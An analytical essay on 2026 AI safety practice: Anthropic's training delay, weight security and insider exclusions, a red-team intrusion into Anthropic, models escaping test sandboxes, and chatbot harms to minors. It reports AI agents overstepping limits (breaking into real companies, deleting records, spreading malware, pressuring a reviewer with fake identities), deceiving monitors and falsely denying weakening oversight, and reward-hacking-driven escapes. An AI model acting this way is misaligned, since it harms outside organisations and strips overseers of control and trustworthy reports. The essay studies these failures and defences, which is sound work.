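Anthropic's promises about competitors do not seem to have required any of this. With other companies only months behind, it could hardly show that nobody else would soon have a similar model, and it had no proof that all of them were safe. In October, after reading Anthropic's filing for investors, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would not slow the pace of AI development on its own. Within five weeks, the company had slowed it at least a little. This is the best evidence so far that a company can use its flexibility to do more than its policy requires.

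How much the delay achieved depends on its purpose. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress. The group estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or eight to twelve hours for each week of waiting, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can start the delayed run with better methods.

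The group expects more from a second measure, Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept this up while AI was taking over its research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. But Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would require many years of slower development and an agreement with China, and he favors pausing AI research as soon as possible.

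In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He had also given the six-week delay the narrower purpose of improving one model's alignment and the security of its weights before training began. The company gets the full six weeks for that work, however little the delay affects the rest of the field. But if training resumes in January as planned, that will be about six months before the Roadmap's deadline for broad security improvements.

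## Protecting model weights against the strongest attackers

The delay to the training run was meant partly to give Anthropic time to secure the next model's weights. A thief who copies the weights escapes the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans. The thief can also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and can give other people copies, which the developer can't get back.

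Unauthorized access to a model is easier to fix than theft of its weights. After Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to selected partners, a group of outsiders gained access. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, they guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming habits, which they knew about from a hack of Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Anthropic could end their access once it identified them. If they had copied the weights, closing their accounts would not have stopped them from using the model.

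### The highest level of security

In 2024 RAND defined five security levels for model weights by the attackers each level should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and SL3 criminal gangs and dishonest employees. SL4 should stop the routine operations of the most capable national hacking agencies, and SL5 should stop those agencies even when stealing the weights is one of their top priorities. Anthropic's ASL levels are a separate scale, and its ASL-3 standard is aimed at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a government.

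RAND called SL5 "currently not possible". It thought reaching that level would probably take help from the national security community, as Karnofsky notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

SL5 takes longer to build and costs more than any other safeguard discussed here because it changes how the whole company works. Engineers can add a filter to an existing model, but to keep out a determined government, a company may have to move its research onto isolated networks, guard its buildings more closely and restrict what staff can do remotely. These measures also continue to slow work once they are in place. If isolation made 1,000 researchers 20% less productive (an invented figure), the company would lose the work of 200 people every year.

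Half-finished weight security may also give much less than half the protection. If a company closes nine of ten routes to the weights, a patient attacker will look for the tenth. A partial biology filter, by contrast, still works for the dangerous subjects it covers.

### How ASL-3 protects the weights

The security half of ASL-3 was more modest. In May 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 controls to prevent or detect theft at each stage of an attack, from getting in, through moving between systems, to taking the weights out. They include measures that many security-conscious organisations use, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights and allowing staff computers to run only approved programs.

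Anthropic's limits on outgoing data are less common. They exploit the fact that model weights are very large files. If a secure system can send out only a small amount of data per second, a thief inside it needs a long time to remove a whole model, and unusual traffic may give the theft away. The minimum time is simple to calculate:

time needed = size of the file / rate at which the thief can send it

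Suppose that a model's weights take up one terabyte, and compare them with 20 megabytes of documents or program code.

| Rate available to the thief | Time to remove the weights | Time to remove the documents or code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabyte per second | 17 minutes | 0.02 seconds |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 20 seconds |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 3 minutes 20 seconds |

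At the lowest rate, the security team has 116 days to notice the theft. A thief might reduce that to 29 days by compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, probably with some loss of quality. The company also can't set the limit as low as it likes, because its model's answers have to reach customers.

Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and expected to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected, even after breaking into much of the company's network. To set the limits, Anthropic also had to learn what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect other attacks.

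But limits of this kind give almost no protection to smaller secrets. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, in a routine update. Built In's *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week* (2026) reports that about 512,000 lines leaked. At 40 characters a line, that is roughly the 20 megabytes in the table. Five days earlier, a badly configured system had exposed nearly 3,000 internal files. A written account of how to train a better model would also be small enough to get out in seconds, and a competitor might value it almost as much as the weights.

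### The employees the standard left out

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard no longer required protection against weight theft by employees with any access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called such employees sophisticated insiders and described the change as minor.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disagreed the day after the release. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2024), a thread of short posts he had begun the year before, he objected that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" is not how safety policies should work. Anthropic hadn't explained which systems it meant or how many people could use them. Greenblatt thought that if the phrase covered everyone who works with the weights outside a tightly restricted interface, it might exclude a large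 share of the technical staff.

The exclusion also matters for outside attacks, because criminals often break into an employee's account and use that person's access. A company that can't stop its own engineer from taking the weights may also be unable to stop a gang that has taken over the engineer's laptop. Greenblatt added that employees can judge security most easily by asking how they would steal the weights themselves. If the standard no longer covers theft by employees, they have less ground for complaint when they find they could do it easily.

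Anthropic defended the change by arguing that theft contributes little to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. It thought an amateur who wants help with a weapon is unlikely to steal a model first, and that the risks from a model able to do an entry-level researcher's work didn't depend on theft either. Greenblatt replied that somebody else might steal the model because it was valuable, and copies could then spread to people who wanted weapons. He also expected a model just above the research threshold to speed up AI research by perhaps 1.5 times, which would help a less careful developer. ASL-3 security also had to be good enough for every model up to the ASL-4 threshold, including models far more capable than Opus 4.

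Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had briefly broken its own policy, which required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could no longer rule out that a model needed it. If its controls met only the new standard, it had violated the policy until it changed the wording. Outsiders couldn't tell whether this had happened, and Greenblatt acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep up.

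Owen Cotton-Barratt replied with a partial defence. A company that starts with a poor understanding of a risk may learn more as the decision approaches and sensibly conclude that a lower standard is enough. Outsiders can't tell from a last-minute change whether the company is being honest or looking for an excuse, so Cotton-Barratt suggested a public comment period before such changes take effect. This would take little effort, but Greenblatt didn't think the lower standard mattered much for Opus 4, so a few weeks of comment would have been useful mainly as practice for later models.

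According to Karnofsky's account nine months later, some people at Anthropic had believed that ASL-3 should stop even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, while others had never thought this was the goal. He considers that goal unrealistic in the time available. The new wording therefore brought the policy closer to what some staff already took it to mean. Until eight days before the release, the published standard had been stricter than what some of them were trying to build.

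### Weights and everything else

Karnofsky doubts that protecting model weights deserved so much of the effort. He credits the ASL-3 deadline with making Anthropic expand its security team faster, and he thinks the limits on outgoing data were a fairly good bet. But he worries that the company neglected "unsexy" security work, the many small improvements that protect against a wide range of attacks. He accepts some responsibility because he stressed weight security himself before he understood how hard it is to protect weights from the strongest attackers.

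In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral provided a test of this view by setting AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic, under a programme that invites outsiders to find weaknesses. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through ordinary sales, personnel and IT software made by other companies, and reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

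Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of business systems, but did not confirm that it had reached any weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside products. A spokesperson said, "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us" (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic shut off Cathedral's access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing everything it had done.

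Both companies had reasons to present the episode as they did. Cathedral sells AI security tools to governments and businesses, so an alarming result is good advertising, while Anthropic was preparing to go public. The most useful opinion comes from Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, who read Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's reporting, Stamos thought the researchers had found a serious problem. He thought every company struggles with the risks of connecting outside software to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed them better.

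The intrusion supports Karnofsky's worry about neglected basics, since Anthropic had spent heavily on protecting one asset and the intruders came in through office software. It doesn't show that the work on weights caused the weakness, because a company that hadn't adopted ASL-3 might have used the same products in the same way. Nor does it show that the weights were safe. Cathedral was working under the programme's rules and said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, so its agents may never have tried to reach the weights. The failed attempts on Anthropic's own software are better evidence that the company's core systems were harder to enter than its peripheral ones, though only Anthropic has described those attempts.

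Business records can also help an attacker steal model weights. Internal messages show who works on which model and how colleagues write to one another, which an attacker needs to know to impersonate one of them. The attacker would probably target an employee with access to the systems that process weights, the group that Anthropic had excluded from the ASL-3 standard.

Anthropic had by then adopted Karnofsky's priorities, at least on paper. One of its Roadmap goals, "Leveling up across the board", is to complete a strong majority of a long list of ordinary security improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic's stated reason is that security depends on the weakest link and so requires "a large number of small things". The full list isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it included connections to other companies' software before Cathedral used them.

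### Trying isolation on a small scale

Alongside this broad goal, Anthropic planned "moonshot" projects, ambitious research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It listed seven candidates in February 2026. One was to let staff use the models only through a controlled interface, without access to the raw weights. Another was to continuously vet people in high-risk jobs. Both addressed the insider problem that Greenblatt had raised, but Anthropic chose neither as a moonshot.

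By 2 April Anthropic had chosen two others. One was a small mock research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few tightly limited remote connections and matching physical protection. Anthropic wanted to learn what its daily work would be like under those conditions and how much slower it would be. It planned to list the necessary parts and estimate costs and timelines by 15 May.

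On 5 May Anthropic postponed that deadline to 30 September and moved the people to the broad security goal, where it expected greater benefits. It also said that, after early discussions, it doubted it could make isolated networks work within the one to two years in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. The two March leaks, only weeks earlier, may have made ordinary security look more urgent, but Anthropic didn't give them as a reason.

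In October Anthropic announced that it had built the prototype after all. It had run real workloads in isolated environments to see how much isolation would reduce productivity, and had examined the systems that would take longest to change. It had listed the controls it would need and begun to introduce them, but had done little about physical security. It planned to move inference systems, the computers that run finished models, into isolated environments "in the near future".

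Anthropic hasn't explained why it changed its mind, and the change may be small. Running a finished model is easier to isolate than research, because a few narrow connections can be enough to take in questions and send out answers. Researchers constantly write new code, install outside software, move data and start experiments, all of which isolation makes harder. Anthropic could therefore have been right both to doubt in May that it could isolate the whole company within two years and to isolate part of it in October. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* noted that in July, after Anthropic's models had got out of test environments, the company still stopped short of promising fully isolated testing.

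The prototype was valuable partly because Anthropic had little idea what isolation would cost. Suppose isolation would prevent $500 million of expected harm and is equally likely to cost $200 million or $1 billion. The average cost is $600 million, so a company that has to decide immediately shouldn't build it. Now suppose a $10 million prototype would reveal the true cost. Half the time, the company finds that isolation costs $200 million, builds it and gains $300 million. The other half of the time, it stops. The expected gain is $150 million, or $140 million after paying for the prototype.

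A company learns less than that from a real prototype. Anthropic's prototype left out most physical security, so it will tend to underestimate the burden of the full system. If the prototype was unbearably slow, the company can conclude that the complete version would be too. If it was tolerable, the company still has to find out how much the guards, buildings and locked rooms would add. A small trial may also miss problems that appear only when thousands of people share the system. And it can't show how likely a government is to attack, which matters as much to the decision as the burden does.

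Anthropic has not published how much the isolated environments reduce productivity. Publishing that figure would help other developers make the same choice with less guesswork, and would reveal little to a thief about Anthropic's defences.

The other moonshot, which Anthropic now calls inference verification, addresses tampering. An attacker who can change a model's weights might sabotage the model or make it serve the attacker's goals, without stealing anything. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began attaching digital signatures to all the text its models produce internally. The signatures have already revealed one extremely rare fault, which was harmless. This suggests the system can detect small irregularities, though a skilled attacker would also try to forge the signatures. Within six months,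 the project had produced something Anthropic could use, while isolation, begun at the same time, was still mostly a plan.

### Starting now or improving broadly

The case for starting work now on SL5, the highest level of security, is that it takes years to build. Suppose that full isolation takes five years and that a powerful government will badly want the weights two years from now. A company that starts today will be exposed for three years, while one that waits until the threat is obvious will be exposed for five. So being unable to finish SL5 in time is a poor reason not to start.

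Delaying some of the work also makes it more expensive. Anthropic is building its own data centres, and it's usually cheaper to design strong physical security into a building than to add it later. For that reason, the company added data centre security to its broad goal in October, even though the isolation prototype had mostly left out physical protection.

Karnofsky bases his case for broad improvement on what a company can achieve alone. He saw Anthropic as choosing between two ways to approach the ASL-4 and ASL-5 goals. It could try "Hail Marys", long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve steadily and hope that the strictest requirements would not apply soon. A company that put most of its security staff on isolation would remain exposed for years to criminals, careless suppliers and dishonest employees. Even if it succeeded, a government could steal a similar model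 from a less secure competitor. This last argument is weaker when one company is clearly ahead, because its weights are then more worth stealing than a competitor's.

Most of the effort over the next two years seems better directed at broad security improvements. The known failures at Anthropic came from misconfigured systems, a mistaken software release and other companies' products, and fixing such problems also makes theft harder for a government. But the case for this approach depends on when the strongest attackers become interested, which may be soon. Anthropic has already met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, and under the old policy its staff had expected a similar threshold to require protection against government-backed thieves.

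A company can do both by choosing the parts of SL5 that take longest and will be useful even if it never reaches the full standard. Isolated inference qualifies because it protects the weights of finished models from criminals as well as governments and disrupts researchers relatively little. Physical security at data centres still under construction also qualifies. Full isolation of research doesn't yet, because it would slow almost everyone and its benefit depends on government help, which a company can request but whose timing it can't control.

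## Test environments that did not hold

Companies isolate their systems partly to prevent theft of their models. During 2026 they found that they also needed isolation to stop their models from breaking into other people's systems, and needed it sooner than they had prepared for. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own by running programs and trying one approach after another. Many of the break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability, which companies run partly to decide what safeguards a model needs.

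### What happened, and who noticed

The usual hacking test is called capture the flag. The tester hides a piece of information on a machine in a made-up company's network and tells the model to break in and get it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three such tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations instead. Anthropic had looked for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models and data.

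More cases came out over the following months. The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers one of the institute's own tests, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) covers two more incidents at OpenAI. In October, Fortune reported that a small Anthropic model had sent a false tip to the police.

| Date in 2026 | Setting | What the model did | How long it took to come to light |
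| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | Anthropic hacking test | Broke into outside systems | Anthropic found it in August |
| From April | Three Anthropic hacking tests | Broke into three organisations | Anthropic found all three on 24 July |
| June | OpenAI agent | Got round restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal | The government learned of it in September |
| July | OpenAI test | Escaped and entered Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July |
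| July | Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders | About two months |
| 25–28 July | AISI hacking test | Took 19 unauthorised actions, some against real people | AISI noticed on 28 July and contained it within about an hour |
| 20 September | OpenAI research model | Reached an outside chatbot from a restricted training environment | An alarm went off within 15 minutes |

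Meta and Google had similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. By 16 October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

The known damage was modest. In Anthropic's most harmful case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database holding several hundred rows of real data, and Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed within about an hour, then used one victim's credentials to get further into that company's systems. AISI found no real-world harm from its test, but only because people were careful. In the worst episode, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project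 and invented false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused.

The delays in detecting these incidents are more troubling than the damage. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic's first search, of 141,006 test runs, missed the January case. It then scanned about 481 million records of model activity, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. AISI was much quicker, but it was also lucky in a way, because nobody was watching the test itself. Its general security monitoring spotted unusual traffic leaving the building's research systems.

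### Why the barriers failed

Anthropic's tests ran in an environment built by an outside partner, Irregular. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did. Neither company had checked. The instructions also didn't say which systems Claude was allowed to attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration, when it needed several.

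Anthropic already had another safeguard, the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which would have blocked all three of the incidents the company reported in July. But testers switch such filters off because they can't measure how dangerous the underlying model is while the filters are on.

OpenAI's barrier failed because one internal service that its isolated agents were allowed to use had a flaw nobody knew about, according to the technology news site The Stack. The agents got from that service into OpenAI's own network and then onto the internet. Hugging Face described many thousands of separate actions. Checking the settings would not have revealed this flaw, though it would have caught Anthropic's open connection.

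AISI had no barrier of this kind. It deliberately left internet access on so that its agents could fetch tools and the test would reflect what a capable attacker could do. This had seemed an acceptable risk with weaker models, and AISI admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Some of its instructions were also faulty and led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without exceeding the permitted limits. The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, since agents also exceeded the limits in runs where they had what they needed.

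Companies run these tests so often that even very rare behavior is likely to appear. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 100,000, the chance that it does so at least once in 141,006 independent runs is 76%. A company that saw nothing alarming in a few hundred runs would have learned almost nothing about what to expect from the rest.

The true rate depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic's three July cases involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. Most of Anthropic's runs probably never encountered an open connection, so the two rates aren't fairly comparable. AISI's nine runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used.

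### A faulty connection or a faulty model

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to get a model to behave as its developers intend. The distinction affects which safeguards are needed. If Claude attacked real companies only because it believed a false statement in its instructions, closing the connection and correcting the instructions would mostly solve the problem. But if it would have attacked them anyway, those fixes would not address the greater danger, which is its willingness to attack real companies.

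By September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points in its records, changing the evidence the model saw each time. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier part of the run were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also found that the model was reckless, meaning it was willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

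Opus 4.7, by contrast, realised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise included it, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model became much less likely to go ahead. Stating in the instructions what was off limits might therefore have prevented the most harmful incident.

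In the last of the three July cases, an unreleased research model realised that its target was real and stopped on its own. Anthropic had taken some comfort from this because the model was the newest of those involved, but in most replays the same model kept attacking.

AISI's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), is less encouraging about instructions. When AISI replayed its scenario with Mythos 5, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often said attacking would be harmful. It could recognise the harm and still attack, so a clearer warning is unlikely to be enough for that model.

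In Anthropic's simulation of a faulty exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result does not establish how often they would attack a real target.

Training may be part of the cause. Companies train models on many practice tasks, and some of these tasks have flaws that let a model earn its reward by cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It misbehaved worse than both the same model before this training and Anthropic's released models. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its practice tasks for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of them as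 faulty. It thinks this work may have prevented worse incidents, and that the flaws it missed may have contributed to the ones that happened. Both are plausible, but Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's reasoning.

### What the companies had prepared for

Companies knew that a model might act harmfully on its own, but their published plans gave more attention to people misusing it. In a December 2025 statement on hacking risks, OpenAI described threat modelling as a way to find out how AI abilities "could be weaponized". Asking how attackers might use a model doesn't naturally lead to asking what an agent might do during a test when no attacker is involved.

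OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. OpenAI had not placed the models that broke into Hugging Face at that level, so the framework did not require those safeguards for them. The threshold was set to prevent catastrophes, but models below it still caused an expensive accident. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking, but Astra was not involved in the break-in.

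Anthropic had a similar gap. In a pilot risk report on its models from summer 2025, it argued that they posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. That may well have been true, but an AI developer can rule out catastrophe and still be unprepared for smaller harms, such as an intrusion into one company's database.

Both companies also put their protections where they thought the danger was greatest. In an older description of its research systems, OpenAI mentions extra isolation for "some higher-risk tasks". Before the summer, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on models its own staff used and on its largest training runs, and did not monitor every run that gave a model tools.

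Anthropic came closer to foreseeing the problem. In early April its security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. If the engineers stayed for two months on average, the work took 25 years of engineering time. But in this effort Anthropic overlooked tests, especially those that partners ran, and it usually reviewed only a sample of their records afterwards.

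There had been warnings about the models too. Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos Preview used reckless means to search for users' credentials. On 20 July, the day before the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI described a model that had openly worked around a scanner meant to restrict it. Each step the model took looked acceptable, but nobody would have approved the result. OpenAI had paused its staff's use of the model and rebuilt the safeguards. Mowshowitz praised the pause and thought none of the failures was really unexpected. He complained that people had become numb and responded to bad behavior only when it got in the way of a planned release.

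Some people inside these companies had foreseen the general danger, but the particular combination of conditions was harder to predict. Anthropic says it had never tested a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. The companies did not need to predict that combination to check whether a supposedly sealed environment was sealed.

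### Cheap precautions and expensive ones

Suppose that checking every test environment and stating clear limits in every set of instructions costs $500,000 a year, and that a break-in costs the company $10 million in repairs, legal work and lost research time. The checks are worth the money if they cut the yearly chance of a break-in by more than five percentage points. Now suppose that taking all advanced training offline costs $100 million. Even a certain break-in would cost less than that, so the company could justify the safeguard only if it believed it was also preventing something far worse. These figures are invented, but the measures that companies adopted fall roughly into these two groups.

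Most of Anthropic's new rules for testing partners take little effort to follow. Before each test, partners must verify that the environment is closed and that the exercise has a solution, since a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere. They must state what is off limits, and write it as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim about the environment that may be false. They must also watch runs as they happen. In the January incident, Claude broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task, which suggests that giving the model a way to give up would be another easy precaution.

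Putting even these measures in place interrupted work. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own hacking tests, and held back some of its riskier training for several weeks. It built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. In later checks, its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior seen in the incidents. Separate monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's argument that everything was simulated led them to the same conclusion.

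In October Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, October 2026). This went further than the August rules, which had allowed exceptions. Separately, Anthropic delayed a large training run in November.

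OpenAI's measures were more disruptive from the start. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped running its advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It wrote that the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August, many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety research first.

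Those measures still didn't prevent the incident of 20 September. A research model trying to answer a question found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also abandoned training the model involved and planned to start again.

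OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the replacement for the failed shutdown, a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself goes down. With this system and an immediate decision to intervene, the September run would have ended within about 19 minutes instead of lasting nearly three hours. Raising and acknowledging the alarm would have taken almost all of those 19 minutes, so a faster shutdown would save very little time.

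Companies also need to protect their monitoring systems. ABC News reported in October that OpenAI's agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied having done so.

*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that on 23 October OpenAI stopped giving its most advanced models internet access during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company used its strongest models to attack the new barriers, and that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks meant to be separate. It is better for OpenAI to learn this from its own tests than from another victim. The result also means a barrier that passes inspection this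 year can fail against next year's model, so the company has to keep running these attacks.

Isolation also makes tests less informative. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it. A model tested offline may look less capable than it would be with internet access, so a company could underestimate the danger of misuse and build too little protection against it. AISI's answer is to control connections individually and require a reason for each one. This keeps some realism but takes more work than switching the internet on or off.

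### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI also changed the steps a model goes through before release. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run of this type. The documentation would ideally be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power require. OpenAI treats that as an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to predict. By November, OpenAI required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. It said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

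OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters reported on 28 September that it had shelved the model. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, which is similar to the fault that had caused the summer's incidents. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited between two and six weeks longer for a new flagship. OpenAI has not said how much developing the shelved model cost.

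That seems worth it to keep a model with that fault away from the public, but it is weaker evidence that the tests are reliable. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can reveal dangerous abilities but can't rule them out, and the same applies to bad behavior. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 would behave.

### When the choice became a legal one

Until the summer, it was mostly engineers who decided whether a test machine could reach the internet. After the break-ins, governments became involved, starting with those whose own systems the models had entered. In Australia, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent had seen individual patients' records. The prime minister accepted that the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare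 breach* (November 2026). In Philadelphia, the police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip, which had gone straight to a spam folder. Faster detection and prompt notification would have addressed much of that complaint, and both cost far less than perfect containment.

In the United States, the Hugging Face break-in prompted a Senate investigation. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios reported that Anthropic thought the inquiry might lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

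The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so what a company has said publicly about its safeguards may matter as much as the safeguards themselves. This gives companies a reason to describe their protections accurately. It may also make them less willing to publish their failures, which other developers have been learning from. Anthropic, for example, found its own incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one.

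Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI law has allowed the European Commission to examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

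The law may not apply to these break-ins. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers believe a research exemption covers this kind of testing. Such an exemption is sensible because a developer has to study a dangerous model before it can know what protections to build, and heavy rules at that stage could lead companies to test less. But the organisations that Claude broke into had not agreed to take part in any research. If the exemption covers a test that reaches the open internet, a company's duties under the law begin only after the stage when most of these break-ins happened.

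The outcome will affect which safeguards companies build. A large fine would push them towards more protection, especially the kind an inspector can check. An inspector can fairly easily verify whether a network is closed, but even Anthropic, with full access to its own model, took more than a month to conclude that Mythos 5 had been reckless as well as misinformed.

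## Protecting minors who use chatbots

Companies learned about the danger to children through ordinary use of their chatbots, whereas they had found out about the break-ins through model testing or network monitoring. Teenagers turned to chatbots for company and advice, some of them died by suicide, and their parents sued. Character.AI and OpenAI added most of their protections for minors after the lawsuits began.

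### A product built on attachment

Character.AI lets people create AI characters and chat with them. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) describes how the characters acted as friends, therapists and even romantic partners to users under 18. State attorneys general counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The true number of minors may be higher, since a child can enter a false date of birth.

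Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a breakdown that Dupré describes as closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company that October. Two Texas families sued in December, accusing it of psychologically abusing children aged 11 and 17. They alleged that a chatbot told one child to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time (Fortune, 2025). Character.AI settled several such lawsuits in early 2026, so no jury decided in those cases whether its chatbots contributed to the deaths.

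After the first lawsuit, Character.AI began showing a suicide helpline to users who mentioned harming themselves, and added clearer reminders that the characters weren't real people. It introduced a more restricted model for teenagers in December 2024 and activity reports for parents in March 2025. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats by 25 November. By then the Federal Trade Commission was questioning seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, about how their chatbots affected children. Character.AI said questions from regulators were part of the reason for the ban.

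The ban took effect 13 months after the first lawsuit and 21 months after Setzer's death. With it, the company gave up the teenage customers that the earlier measures had let it keep. The ban also shut out teenagers who used the characters harmlessly, for instance to write stories, which is a loss even if the ban was right.

### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

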